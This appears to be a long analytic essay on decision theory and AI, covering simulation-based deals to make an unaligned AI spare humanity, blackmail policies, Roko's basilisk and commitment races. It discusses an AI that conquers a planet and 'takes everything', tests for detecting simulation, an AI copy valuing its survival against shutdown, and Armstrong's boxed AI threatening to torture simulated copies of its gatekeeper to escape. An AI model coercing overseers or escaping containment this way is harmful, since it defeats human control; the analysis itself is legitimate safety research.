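Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that an agent can have reason to think she is simulated even if nobody else has exactly her experience. He imagines nine simulated people and one unsimulated person waking in white rooms, each with a different random number on one hand. Someone who sees a 3 has an experience that nobody else has, but she should still think there is a 90% chance that she is simulated, because a simulated person was as likely to get the 3 as the unsimulated one. Her evidence should lower that probability only if an unsimulated person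 would be more likely to have it than a simulated one.

Carlsmith illustrates the point with a scientist who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulations of her, each with exactly her present experiences. He thinks that in her place he would be uneasy about believing he was the original. If her scanner couldn't reproduce the random speckles of light in her visual field, she might argue that she must be the original because no simulation will see *this* speckle, but every simulation could argue the same about its own speckles. If a student then left her a note saying that the scanner now copied speckles too, it would be strange for the note to change her mind about whether she was the original.

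An agent could object that its evidence includes more than how things seem to it. Weatherson mentions the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. If Dr. Evil knows he is on the moon, then he has evidence that Dup lacks, even though they can't feel the difference. Carlsmith replies, as Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers do, that learning about the duplicates can take such knowledge away. A person may ordinarily be confident that she isn't a brain in a vat, but not after finding out that aliens put most human brains in vats overnight.

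This reply works better against Dr. Evil than against the AI with the conquered planet. If Dr. Evil is on the moon, Dup exists too, but if the AI is real, nobody is deceiving anything like it, and its copies exist only in a history that didn't happen. Still, the AI knows that humans promised to show its copies this exact scene and had a 10% chance of being able to, which seems enough to make the scene poor evidence that it won.

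A related worry is that the AI's reasons for doubt come from a world that might be fake. Carlsmith discusses this as an objection to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, which relies on estimates of how much computing power advanced civilisations will have. If we are simulated, we have never seen the world that contains those computers. A faithful copy of the AI has better evidence, because its memories of the time before the war are the real AI's memories. Its estimate of the humans' chances and its knowledge of their promise are therefore as good as the original's.

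An agent that gives even a small probability to its world containing many simulated copies of it may have to conclude that it is almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith discusses an argument for this by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Suppose an agent thinks that, if it is real, there is a 1% chance that its world contains a billion simulations of agents like it. In such a world, it should think it is a billion times more likely to be one of the simulations than the original. Its credence in being simulated must then be at least ten million times its credence in being real. Carlsmith responds by lowering the 1%, but he admits that he doesn't know how an agent should adjust its beliefs overall.

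### What a simulator can fake

Humans with present means could not show whatever they liked to an AI that had conquered a planet and was running its own experiments. Rolf Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) reports one correspondent's suggestion that the AI could use more and more computing power to see whether its universe runs out. The humans would have to discourage it from trying or fake the result of its calculation.

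But the humans who make the promise could wait to run the simulations until their successors have far more computing power than the AI has when it decides. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's estimates that simulating all of humanity's mental history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second. At that rate, the simulation would take at most about a millionth of a second. The estimates assume that the simulators take shortcuts, such as leaving out the inside of the Earth and most of the detail in distant stars. Bostrom suggests that if someone noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit the memory out of that person's brain.

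Simulations that fool only some of the copies might not be enough. Suppose that the AI runs a test that the real world always passes, but that the simulated worlds pass for only 500 of the 1,000 copies. The other 500 learn that they are simulated, spare humanity and collect their rewards, but this does not sway the real AI. A thirding AI that sees its world pass still has a credence of 50/50.9, or about 0.98, in being a copy. But by sparing humanity it now gains an expected 0.0098 planet and gives up an expected 0.0177, so under CDT it takes everything. Under the original terms, more than 900 of the copies must live in worlds that pass for the AI to spare humanity.

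*Message to Any Future AI* argues that an AI is probably inside a testing simulation with an unknown number of levels. An AI that broke out of one level could still be inside another, so passing a test need not prove that it is outside the simulation.

Nelson lists six ways in which an AI could be "deterrence-proof", and only some of them involve evidence:

- It might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation.
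- Its way of reasoning might depart from ideal Bayesian reasoning and lead it to reject the idea.
- Its makers, who think that their own world is real, might build in the axiom that the AI's world is real too.
- It might have evolved, with "I will act as though I am not in a simulation" surviving because it was useful.
- If it followed something like EDT, it might create many simulated copies of itself.
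- It might have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation, or a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it.

He counts the first four as irrational in the sense that AIs in this situation would do better on average if they accepted that they might be simulated. That is close to an ex ante standard, and an AI that cared only about its real self could reject it. The fifth item is Dr. Evil's side of the brain race. An EDT agent might regard making copies of its present situation as good news, because if it is the kind of agent that makes them, it is more likely to be one of its own copies than one of the humans'. Michael Vassar commented on Nelson's post that the AI might also think some other kind of simulation more likely, or might bet everything on a tiny chance of an infinite payoff available only if it was real. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth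 trying given the stakes.

### Whether to look

Suppose the AI has a perfect test of whether it is real. If an updateful AI runs the test and learns that it is real, it will take everything, no matter how many copies it previously thought there were.

This makes the test very attractive, provided that humans reward copies whether or not the copies look. But humans have a reason not to reward copies that look, because a copy that knows it is a copy shows nothing about what the real AI would do. The table gives the expected gain, in planets, for a thirding CDT agent before it looks, compared with taking everything straight away.

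| What the AI does | If copies that look can still earn the reward | If copies that look earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Spares humanity without looking | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Looks, and spares humanity only if it is a copy | 0.0099 | 0 |

In the second column, the AI does better to stay ignorant because looking would cause it to lose the reward if it is a copy. It doesn't need any special aversion to knowledge to make this choice.

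An AI that intends to run a planet could find it difficult to stay ignorant of whether it is simulated. It will want to do physics and explore, and it may accidentally discover that it is real. An updateful AI that had spared humanity because it might be in a simulation could then take everything, even a year later.

The AI could bind itself to spare humanity whether or not it turns out to be simulated, and then investigate freely. While a CDT agent is still unsure, it has a causal reason to do this if the humans will reward simulated copies that bind themselves. Some proposed deals require this commitment. Once the agent knows that it is real, it no longer has that reason, because by binding itself it would give up a planet and gain nothing.

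A UDT agent doesn't need to protect itself from its own later choices in this way. It has already decided what to do after each possible result, so running the test can't change its mind. It may still decline to run the test if humans pay nothing to copies that run it, but only to avoid losing the payment.

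## When refusing threats is the best policy, and when it is not

An updateless agent decides how it would answer a threat before anyone makes one, and people who favour updateless decision theory usually expect such an agent to refuse. If blackmailers threaten only those they expect to give in, an agent whose policy is to refuse receives no threats and loses nothing by the policy. An updateful agent that has already received a threat can't undo it, so it gives in if it expects refusing to be worse. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to threaten it.

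*On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If she demands hush money and he refuses, he will expose her as a blackmailer and his indiscretion will become public, which will hurt them both. Paying is better for him, and Stormy knows this, so she makes the demand. She would have left him alone if she had expected him to refuse.

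Once the demand arrives, a CDT agent in Donald's place pays, because refusing would cause his disgrace. An EDT agent who is sure that the demand is real also pays. Being a refuser is normally evidence against being threatened, since Stormy seldom threatens refusers, but he already knows that she has threatened him. Before Stormy chose her victim, either agent would have chosen to bind himself to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without having bound himself, because Stormy would probably not have threatened him if his decision procedure output "refuse" for such demands.

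Schwarz thinks this advice is plainly wrong when the demand is small. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer 1 dollar. He is certain he will never face a similar choice again, so refusing would do nothing for his reputation. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but makes occasional mistakes, so even a follower of FDT could receive the demand. Under FDT, he should refuse because someone who refuses would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who has already received it.

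He also points out that, oddly, the benefits FDT attributes to refusal come from histories in which nobody threatens the man, so he has nothing to refuse. In any history where he refuses, he has received a threat, so FDT has to be evaluating what would happen if it recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if he refused. This is a good argument for having a policy of refusal, but someone who only wants to know what to do with the letter in his hand may find it irrelevant.

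One commenter replies that a blackmailer who never made mistakes would not send the demand to a follower of FDT, so the case in which FDT does badly could not occur. Schwarz answers that he meant a blackmailer who can be wrong. Another commenter relays a suggestion that the man reading the demand might be only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz says he is sure that he is the real one.

He could not be so sure if the blackmailer made predictions by running simulations. Suppose Stormy always runs one exact simulation of Donald reading her demand, and sends the real demand only if the simulated Donald pays. The payment is 1 dollar, exposure is as bad as losing 100 dollars, and the simulated Donald cares what happens to the real one. An EDT agent now refuses, because if he refuses, so does the simulation, and the real Donald never receives the demand. If he pays, the real Donald loses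 a dollar.

Under CDT, Donald can rationally either pay or refuse, depending on which he expects to do. If he expects to pay, he thinks there is an even chance that he is the simulation. Refusing would save the real Donald 1 dollar if he is the simulation, but would cost an extra 99 dollars if he is real, so he pays. If he expects to refuse, he knows that the real Donald never gets the demand, so he concludes that he is the simulation. If he paid, Stormy would send the demand to the real Donald, who would refuse it and lose 100 dollars, so he refuses. Refusing is the better policy, but a CDT agent who starts out expecting to pay has no reason to change.

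### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Economists and philosophers debated such policies long before FDT. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyses how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his own options, since threatening someone who cannot comply is pointless. David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Schwarz thinks Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) closely resembles FDT.

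Derek Parfit disagreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines two people on a desert island. One has become a *threat-fulfiller*, who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other man work for him by threatening to set it off. The victim could free himself by visibly becoming a *threat-ignorer*, because the bomber would then have nothing to gain from further threats. Parfit agrees that this change would be rational. But if the bomber threatened him anyway, ignoring the threat would get both of them killed, and Parfit thinks ignoring it would be irrational, even though the victim had good reason to become a threat-ignorer.

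On Parfit's view, one can admit that refusers tend to do better and still advise Donald to pay. Someone designing an agent, or an agent that can still choose its own policy, only needs to know whether refusing is the better policy and doesn't have to settle this dispute.

### How many threats a refuser can afford

Suppose an agent with a policy of complying receives a threat with probability 0.5 and pays 1 dollar to avert it, so its expected loss is 50 cents. An agent with a policy of refusing receives a threat with probability e and suffers 100 dollars of harm, so its expected loss is 100e dollars. Refusing is better only if e is below 0.005. UDT recommends whichever policy is better, so it recommends refusing if e is 0.001 and complying if e is 0.01. Whether UDT recommends refusing therefore depends on how the people who make threats respond to the agent's policy.

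If compliers receive threats with probability p and lose d by complying, and refusers receive them with probability e and suffer h, refusing is better when eh < pd. Refusing is therefore fairly safe when complying is nearly as bad as the threatened harm, but risky when the demand is small and the harm is terrible, as in Schwarz's 1 dollar case.

Some threateners will misjudge their targets. Suppose blackmailers want to threaten only people who will pay, but mistake a refuser for a payer with probability m. Then e is 0.5m, and refusing is the better policy only if they misjudge fewer than 1 refuser in 100. If the harm were 2 dollars instead of 100, refusing would be better as long as they misjudged fewer than half of refusers. A predictor who has the agent's source code might stay within the 1-in-100 limit, but a human blackmailer or a simulator with a crude model of its target probably wouldn't.

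An agent can reduce these mistakes by making its policy easy to see. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests that Donald only needs other people to believe he would refuse. That would be enough against Stormy if Donald is a good actor, but not against an opponent who can run a copy of him to find out what he would do.

Other threateners are committed to threatening everyone, whatever response they expect. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 potential blackmailers are like this, and that the agent will meet one potential blackmailer. Always refusing then has an expected cost of 20 cents. If the agent could recognise the committed ones and pay only them, its expected cost would be 0.2 cents, but other blackmailers would then have a reason to commit too. Once more than 200 in 1,000 had committed, the agent would have been better off refusing everyone. If instead 10 in 1,000 were committed from the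 start, always refusing would have an expected cost of 1 dollar, which is worse than paying everyone.

So an agent has to estimate how many committed threateners its own policy would create. It can't just ask them, because each has a reason to claim that it would have committed whatever the agent's policy was. Each side also has a reason to commit first.

Some threateners are malicious and enjoy doing harm. If such a person will hurt the agent whether or not it pays, paying wastes money. If he would have hurt the agent even without making a demand, but will keep a promise to stop if paid, a policy of refusing doesn't deter him, and the agent may do better to pay. But a shrewd blackmailer could pretend to be malicious, or even cultivate a taste for cruelty because it makes people pay.

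An agent can also refuse some of the time. Suppose Stormy gains 1 dollar if Donald pays and loses 1 dollar if he exposes her. She profits from threatening him only if he pays more than half the time, so paying with probability 0.49 deters her, provided she can predict this probability but not his decision. If someone threatens him regardless, his expected loss is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 100 = 51.49 dollars, compared with 100 if he always refuses. This policy beats always paying when e is below about 0.0097, nearly twice the threshold for always refusing.

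### The AI that threatens to simulate its gatekeeper

Ordinary blackmailers can study their victims without harming them, but a simulator may have to run a copy of its target to learn whether the target would comply. It can then punish that copy. Dr. Evil's duplicate reads the letter even if Dr. Evil was never going to surrender. If the Philosophy Defense Force tortures every duplicate that refuses, a policy of refusing can prevent the torture only if the Force can predict Dr. Evil's answer before it makes a duplicate.

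The researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined a threat of this kind from an AI confined to a computer, the "box", where it can communicate only by text with a gatekeeper called Dave. The AI tells Dave that unless he lets it out, it will run millions of conscious copies of him and have each one relive his last few minutes. Any copy that refuses to release it will then be tortured for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he isn't one of the copies.

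Let N be the number of copies, T the badness of torture for one of them and L the badness of releasing the AI. As with Dr. Evil, halfing and thirding agree here, and Dave's credence that he is a copy is N/(N + 1). A CDT agent in his place compares N/(N + 1) × T with 1/(N + 1) × L, and releases the AI if NT > L. An EDT agent who cares about all the copies uses the same condition, because his refusal would be evidence that all N of them refuse. If Dave believes the AI, it can make NT exceed any finite L by promising more copies.

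If Dave follows UDT, he also considers whether the AI would make the threat if his policy were to refuse. An AI that can copy Dave accurately can learn from one copy that he would press the reset button. Threatening him would then gain it nothing and would show its makers that it was hostile. If the AI makes the threat with probability p to a gatekeeper who would release it, and carries it out with probability e against one who wouldn't, refusing is better when e × NT is less than p × L. With a million copies, e has to be very small for refusing to be better, so Dave's safety depends on the AI being both accurate and unwilling to torture for no purpose.

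The threat may not be believable. An AI that knows Dave only through typed conversation can't reconstruct his memories, and a confined machine may not be able to run millions of human minds. Dave also can't check whether it has run them. After he refuses, the AI would do better to use its computing power to plan another escape than to carry out the threat.

These doubts don't fully remove the problem, because someone can have reason to think that he is simulated even if no copy matches him exactly, as in Carlsmith's example of the white rooms with random numbers. The AI could invent a Dave with made-up memories, who would have no original to compare himself with. But the less the copies resemble the real Dave, the less he can infer about their decisions from his own. An AI with a poor model of him might also wrongly expect him to give in, and so make the threat.

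Dave could answer with a simulation offer of his own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humans will later have a trustworthy AI and far more computing power. He could promise that they will then run a billion copies of him as he is at this moment and reward those that refuse. That makes an expected 100 million copies, compared with perhaps 1 million in the boxed AI. If Dave is a thirder, he now thinks he is 100 times more likely to be in a simulation that rewards refusal than in one run by the boxed AI. Like Elga's brain race, this favours whoever can credibly promise the most copies.

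The boxed AI could also threaten to torture simulated strangers. This would give Dave no reason to wonder whether he was one of the simulations, but he might still give in if he cared about them. An agent that cares about strangers is easier to threaten this way than one that only wants paperclips, because a simulator can create suffering on its own computers. If a paperclip maximiser only cares how many paperclips there are in the end, making paperclips and then destroying them wouldn't hurt it. The simulator would have to destroy paperclips that would otherwise have lasted, or withhold some that it would otherwise have made.

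### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat from a future superintelligent AI. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that the AI in his scenario, though otherwise devoted to human values, might punish people who had known about dangers to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Expecting punishment would have made people give more, so the AI would have come into being sooner. Others named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put a person at risk.

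The reasoning uses the same kind of link as Newcomb's problem. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code exactly. If the code would make him reward her for leaving him money and punish her for not doing so, she knows this before he exists, so his threat can affect her. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko concluded people should avoid building an AI that would reason this way. He was not asking for donations, and other LessWrong users rejected his argument.

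By the time the AI exists, people have already given or not given. Punishing them would use resources without changing what they did, so an AI that followed CDT wouldn't punish them. An AI that followed something like FDT might carry out the threat if a policy of doing so had made people comply. But if people could reason the same way, they could adopt a policy of refusing, which would remove the AI's reason to threaten them.

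The argument also requires people to know far more about the AI than they do. Bob's code can sway Alice only if she can distinguish a Bob who would really punish her from one who wants her to believe he would but wouldn't do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to such blackmail even if they tried. A person who vaguely imagines a superintelligence isn't running a faithful model of it, so the AI has no reason to make its behaviour depend on what she decides. Yudkowsky also objected that torture and blackmail go against the human values Roko's AI was supposed to serve.

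Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years, which drew far more attention to it and led outsiders to think the site's users believed the argument. In his original comment, he had recommended accepting every beneficial *acausal trade* (a bargain between parties that can predict each other, even if neither can affect the other) and ignoring every attempt at acausal blackmail. He admitted he had no formal proof that this policy was right. An agent following it also has to be able to tell blackmail from trade.

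### What separates a threat from an offer

The sparing case can become a threat with the same amount at stake. Suppose that humans who win give nothing to copies that spare humanity, but respond to a refusal by doing the AI's goals as much harm as losing 10 planets. The table shows the expected results in planets, compared with a world where humans ignore the AI and it takes everything if it wins.

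| | AI spares humanity | AI refuses, and humans do as they promised | AI refuses, and humans drop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |

If humans are certain to do as they promised, sparing humanity is better by 0.1 planet in both rows. But the AI can avoid the threat if humans drop the plan when they find that it would refuse. If they carry out the harm against a refuser with probability t, the AI loses t planets on average by refusing, so it should refuse whenever t is below 0.9. Refusing the offer never yields more than 0.

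To sway such an AI, the victorious humans would have to be very likely to punish it even after seeing their threat fail. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* rejects threats of torture mainly because it is morally wrong to try to make things as bad as possible by another agent's values. Matolcsi adds that Nate Soares, a critic of such plans, may be right that a smart AI wouldn't give in to threats anyway.

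The table's baseline is what the simulator would have done if it had ignored the agent. A proposal is a threat if refusing leaves the agent worse off than this baseline, and an offer if complying leaves it better off and refusing leaves it no worse off. This works well when the simulator has no other reason to help or harm the agent, but less well when the two already have dealings, because it is then hard to say what "ignoring" the agent would mean. For example, a trading partner who cuts a promised payment from 1,000 planets to 100 might describe the remaining 100 as an offer.

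To tell threats from offers, Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion compared a proposal with the "normal and expected" course of events. He meant "expected" to cover both what people predict will happen and what morality requires. In one of his examples, a man who beats his slave every day offers to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick thought the moral comparison should decide such cases.

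Nozick's moral baseline may be the right way to judge whether the slave acts freely, but it doesn't settle which policy is best for him. To choose a policy, an updateless agent needs to know how the other party would have behaved if the agent's policy had been different. If the owner beats the slave out of habit and would go on doing so, refusing gains the slave nothing. If the owner began the beatings to have something to bargain with, a policy of refusing might have prevented them.

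Theories of fair bargaining replace the sharp distinction between threats and offers with a standard for how much each party should gain. Suppose humans who win would give the AI as many as 20 planets to save humanity in the histories where the AI wins. The AI needs more than 9, so both sides gain from any deal in between. If humans know the AI accepts anything above 9, they will offer barely more than that.

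The AI can discourage this by sometimes refusing. Suppose it considers the midpoint, 14.5 planets, fair. Humans would then keep 5.5 planets that they would have been willing to give up. If they offer only 10, they keep 10 such planets when the AI accepts, so the AI accepts with a probability slightly below 0.55. The low offer therefore gains them slightly less than 5.5 planets on average, and they have no reason to make it. The AI still accepts more than half of such offers, so a small disagreement about what is fair doesn't always ruin the deal. It always rejects threats, because a threat would leave it with less than it would have had without any bargain.

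Alex Appel's ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") values (2022) are a more elaborate attempt to define a fair division in games where the players can also hurt each other. They are meant to stop a player from getting a larger share by preparing to do harm. An AI that holds to a standard like this can deter a simulator that adjusts its behaviour to the AI's policy, but not one that makes the same demand of everybody.

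### Planets for compliers, shutdown for refusers

Many real proposals would mix rewards with penalties. Suppose that humans run 1,000 copies of an AI, give planets to those that spare humanity and switch off the rest. This is an offer compared with a world where humans ignored the AI, but a copy that is already running could reasonably compare it with carrying on with its work, and so see the shutdown as a threat.

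Matolcsi denies that his plan is a threat. He argues that an AI with most of the goals it might have will probably be glad that humans ran the simulations, and that humans could let a copy that refuses retire safely on a server. This is convincing for an AI that only counts real planets and so doesn't care whether a simulated copy is shut down. Before it observes anything, it expects to gain planets from the simulations if its policy is to spare humanity, and to lose none if its policy is to refuse.

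Matolcsi proposes different terms for an AI that values its own survival. He would guarantee a copy's survival if it hands power to a new AI that serves humanity. If the copy merely leaves humans alone, it would have a 50% chance of surviving. If it harms them needlessly, it would have at most a 25% chance, and humans would otherwise turn it off.

Whether this plan is a threat depends on how the AI compares being switched off with never having run. Suppose it counts each shutdown as a loss of 1 and considers it neither good nor bad for a copy never to have existed. If humans have a 10% chance of winning and run 1,000 copies, a policy of harming humans leads to an expected 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.75 = 75 shutdowns. This AI would prefer that humans never run the simulations, so the plan is a threat to it, and it has a reason to refuse if refusing would stop humans from running them. An AI that is glad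 of whatever time it gets and doesn't mind being switched off would regard the same plan as an offer.

Humans could make the plan less threatening by letting every copy that refuses keep running on a server, as Matolcsi suggests for the original plan. But if an AI wants only to keep running, a copy that refused would already have what it wanted, so humans would have nothing left to offer it for sparing them.

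## Whether logical correlation with a simulator gives it leverage

A simulator has *leverage* if what it does to simulated copies, or promises them, changes what the real agent does. In the sparing case, an updateless AI expects to gain only 0.1 planet by sparing humanity, so the humans' leverage is fragile.

Let a be the probability that humans who win hand over the 10 planets if the AI's policy is to spare humanity, and b the probability that they hand them over if its policy is to take everything. Sparing humanity is worth 0.1 × 10 × (a − b) − 0.9 × 1 planets to the AI, so the humans have leverage only if a − b exceeds 0.9. Their response must depend on what the AI would really do, and the AI must have reason to believe this. The offer must also outweigh what the AI gives up, and the humans must follow through.

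| Change to the sparing case | Value of sparing humanity, in planets |
|---|---|
| None | +0.1 |
| Humans pay every copy, whatever it does | −0.9 |
| The AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans made the promise | −0.4 |
| Humans offer 8 planets in total instead of 10 | −0.1 |
| The AI knows that humans would keep their promise 1 time in 4 | −0.65 |

Once humans have won, they would be 10 planets richer if they broke their promise. If the AI can foresee that they will break it, the promise doesn't sway the AI. If the AI can't foresee this, a promise the humans mean to break works as well as one they mean to keep.

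Having an accurate model of an agent doesn't always give someone leverage over it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who obtains a trading AI's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least 150 million dollars unless the AI pays the researcher 100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself as an agent that refuses. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, just as it wouldn't bind itself once humans had saved the Sunday backup. The researcher foresees that it will pay and releases the virus. A UDT agent would rewrite itself, and the researcher can work that out from the original code, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

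So the researcher has leverage over the agent that ignores logical correlation. An offer can instead give leverage over the agent that takes it into account, since humans who only read the AI's code can sway a UDT agent but not a CDT agent.

### Running the code, proving facts about it, and guessing

A simulator can run an agent's exact code on the right inputs to find out what the agent would do, and this can sway even a CDT agent.

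One can sometimes prove what a program will do without running it. When two parties are trying to predict each other, this can take much less computation than simulation. If Alice simulates Bob, and Bob decides by simulating Alice, her simulation of Bob contains a simulation of Alice, which contains another of Bob, and so on without end. Proofs can avoid this regress through a result called Payor's lemma.

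Let x be the statement that Alice and Bob both cooperate, and suppose that each cooperates on finding a proof that "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument runs as follows:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" holds trivially. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore extend it into a proof of that conditional.
2. A proof of the conditional would make both of them cooperate. So if x is provable, x is true.
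3. Step 2 has just proved the conditional, which is what each of them was looking for, so they both cooperate.

Neither has simulated the other. The method suits short programs written for the purpose, but nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

If reasoning about distant parties takes little compute, an agent can consider many of them at once, which may also reduce any single simulator's leverage. The agent might do better to follow norms that most of these parties would reward, such as leaving other civilisations alone, than to bargain with one of them.

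Most predictors have neither a copy nor a proof, and must guess from a rough model. In the sparing case, a predictor that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of AI gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Then a − b is only 0.8, so the AI takes everything. The humans would need to be right more than 95% of the time, or to offer more. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which makes a − b 0.5 and raises the offer needed from 9 planets to 18.

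An overall accuracy figure can be misleading, though. If 99% of AIs would take everything, humans could be right 99% of the time by predicting that every AI would, but a − b would be zero.

What the agent knows about the prediction matters too. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor relies on this. MacAskill argues that FDT would recommend two-boxing here because the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. An EDT agent who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor used only her nationality, would also take both boxes, because her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction. Similarly, humans who judged an AI only by which company had trained it would have no leverage over an AI that knew this.

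### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

For an EDT agent, correlation is a matter of degree, and the condition on a − b determines when it is too weak to give the simulator leverage. An FDT agent must also decide which correlations count, and MacAskill argues that this question often has no answer.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means the opposite there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is "really" running. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, so FDT gives no definite advice.

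MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between prediction and mere correlation, when the two differ only by degree. Suppose a brain lesion causes people to one-box and separately causes money to appear in the box. An FDT agent would regard this as mere correlation and take both boxes. Now suppose that someone examines the lesion, predicts one-boxing from it and puts in the money. An FDT agent may then have reason to one-box, although the lesion still causes both the choice and the money. MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which the process linking the lesion to the money gradually becomes more sophisticated, and finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in the series should reverse the right choice.

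The objection about the sharp line is the weaker of the two. Any theory that ranks options by expected value will change its recommendation when a small change tips the balance, and CDT's recommendation can switch in a similar way when an agent is unsure what causes what. The objection about the calculators is harder to dismiss. A defender of FDT can say that we need facts about which computation is running anyway, for example to say whether an agent might be a simulation, but that doesn't explain what those facts consist of.

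*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a recent forum post, makes this point using near-copies. It argues that there could be no answer to whether changing the output of Claude Opus 4.6's algorithm would change the output of Claude Opus 4.7's.

A commenter on the forum post proposes a practical test, which counts two processes as linked if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. The two calculators pass this test, whatever the minus sign means. The commenter also applies it to twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One twin is in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programs are written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Neither difference affects the reasoning, so each twin can infer that the other will choose as it does.

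*Notes on can you control the past* suggests why near-copies may often be close enough. In it, Nate Soares writes that the predictor's past doesn't contain the person who has felt the wind on his face, but could contain the algorithm he uses to decide a simple problem. If so, humans who rebuilt the AI imperfectly would need to reproduce only the part of its reasoning that determines whether it spares them.

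The test makes FDT clearer but brings it closer to EDT, since a gene can also help someone predict a choice. The forum post compares a predictor who reads a gene with one who runs a simulation that makes exactly the same errors, and claims that an FDT agent would two-box against the first and one-box against the second. A commenter replies that if the simulation's output always matches the gene, it doesn't depend on what FDT recommends, so the agent should two-box in both cases. That seems right, because a simulator gains leverage from a model whose answer would have been different if the agent had decided differently, and calling the model a simulation doesn't guarantee this.

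### When the agent can predict the simulator

An AI that has conquered a planet may predict humans much better than they can predict it, but this advantage can hurt both sides. In the "agent simulates predictor" version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Once the agent has worked out whether the opaque box is full, it sees no reason to leave the 1,000 dollars. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

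*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts will bring $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

In the case where the agent gets the million, it uses the standard axioms of set theory but considers only proofs up to some length. The predictor uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. The agent can prove that the predictor's conclusions are sound, so it finds a proof that one-boxing will bring the million. It finds no proof that two-boxing will bring more, so it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

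In the bad case, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The predictor's search is now finite, so the agent can follow it to the end and learn what is in the box. The agent then takes both boxes, whatever it has learned. The predictor can prove this in advance from its stronger axioms, so the agent gets only $1,000.

The same thing could happen in the sparing case if humans read the AI's code. If the AI works out whether they would keep their side of the deal and then treats the answer as settled, it will take everything. The humans can foresee this, so they lose their leverage and the AI loses a deal that was worth having ex ante.

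Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent think only briefly before choosing a policy for how to use the results of further thought. A predictor weaker than the agent can still predict the outcome of this short first stage, so the agent does best to choose one-boxing then. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and the box will still be filled.

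Demski calls this "just a dirty trick" because it comes with no rule for how long the first stage should last. The agent's beliefs may be too crude to support a sensible policy if it chooses too early, but if it waits too long, it will already have worked out what the predictor will do. Martín Soto argues in the comments that no general rule can avoid this trade-off, since an agent can't know which conclusions it would be better off without until it has thought about them.

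### Commitment races

If thinking about another party exposes an agent to that party's commitments, the agent has a reason to make its own commitments first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. He calls agents that look only at the consequences of their acts both bullies and cowards, because they make threats they expect to work and give in to others' credible threats. The race depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, so two agents can be in one even if they live in different eras.

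Both sides may make commitments that conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit, before they know of each other, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

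Suppose the two AIs have 10 planets to divide, and the Nash AI can use no more than 5. Under the Nash solution, each AI gets 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash AI gets 3⅓ and the other gets 6⅔. Each AI asks only for what it considers fair, but together they ask for 11⅔ planets, and each is bound to punish the other for bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could reach such a foolish outcome, because the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they have had time to become wise. Damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely result, only that the stakes justify more thought.

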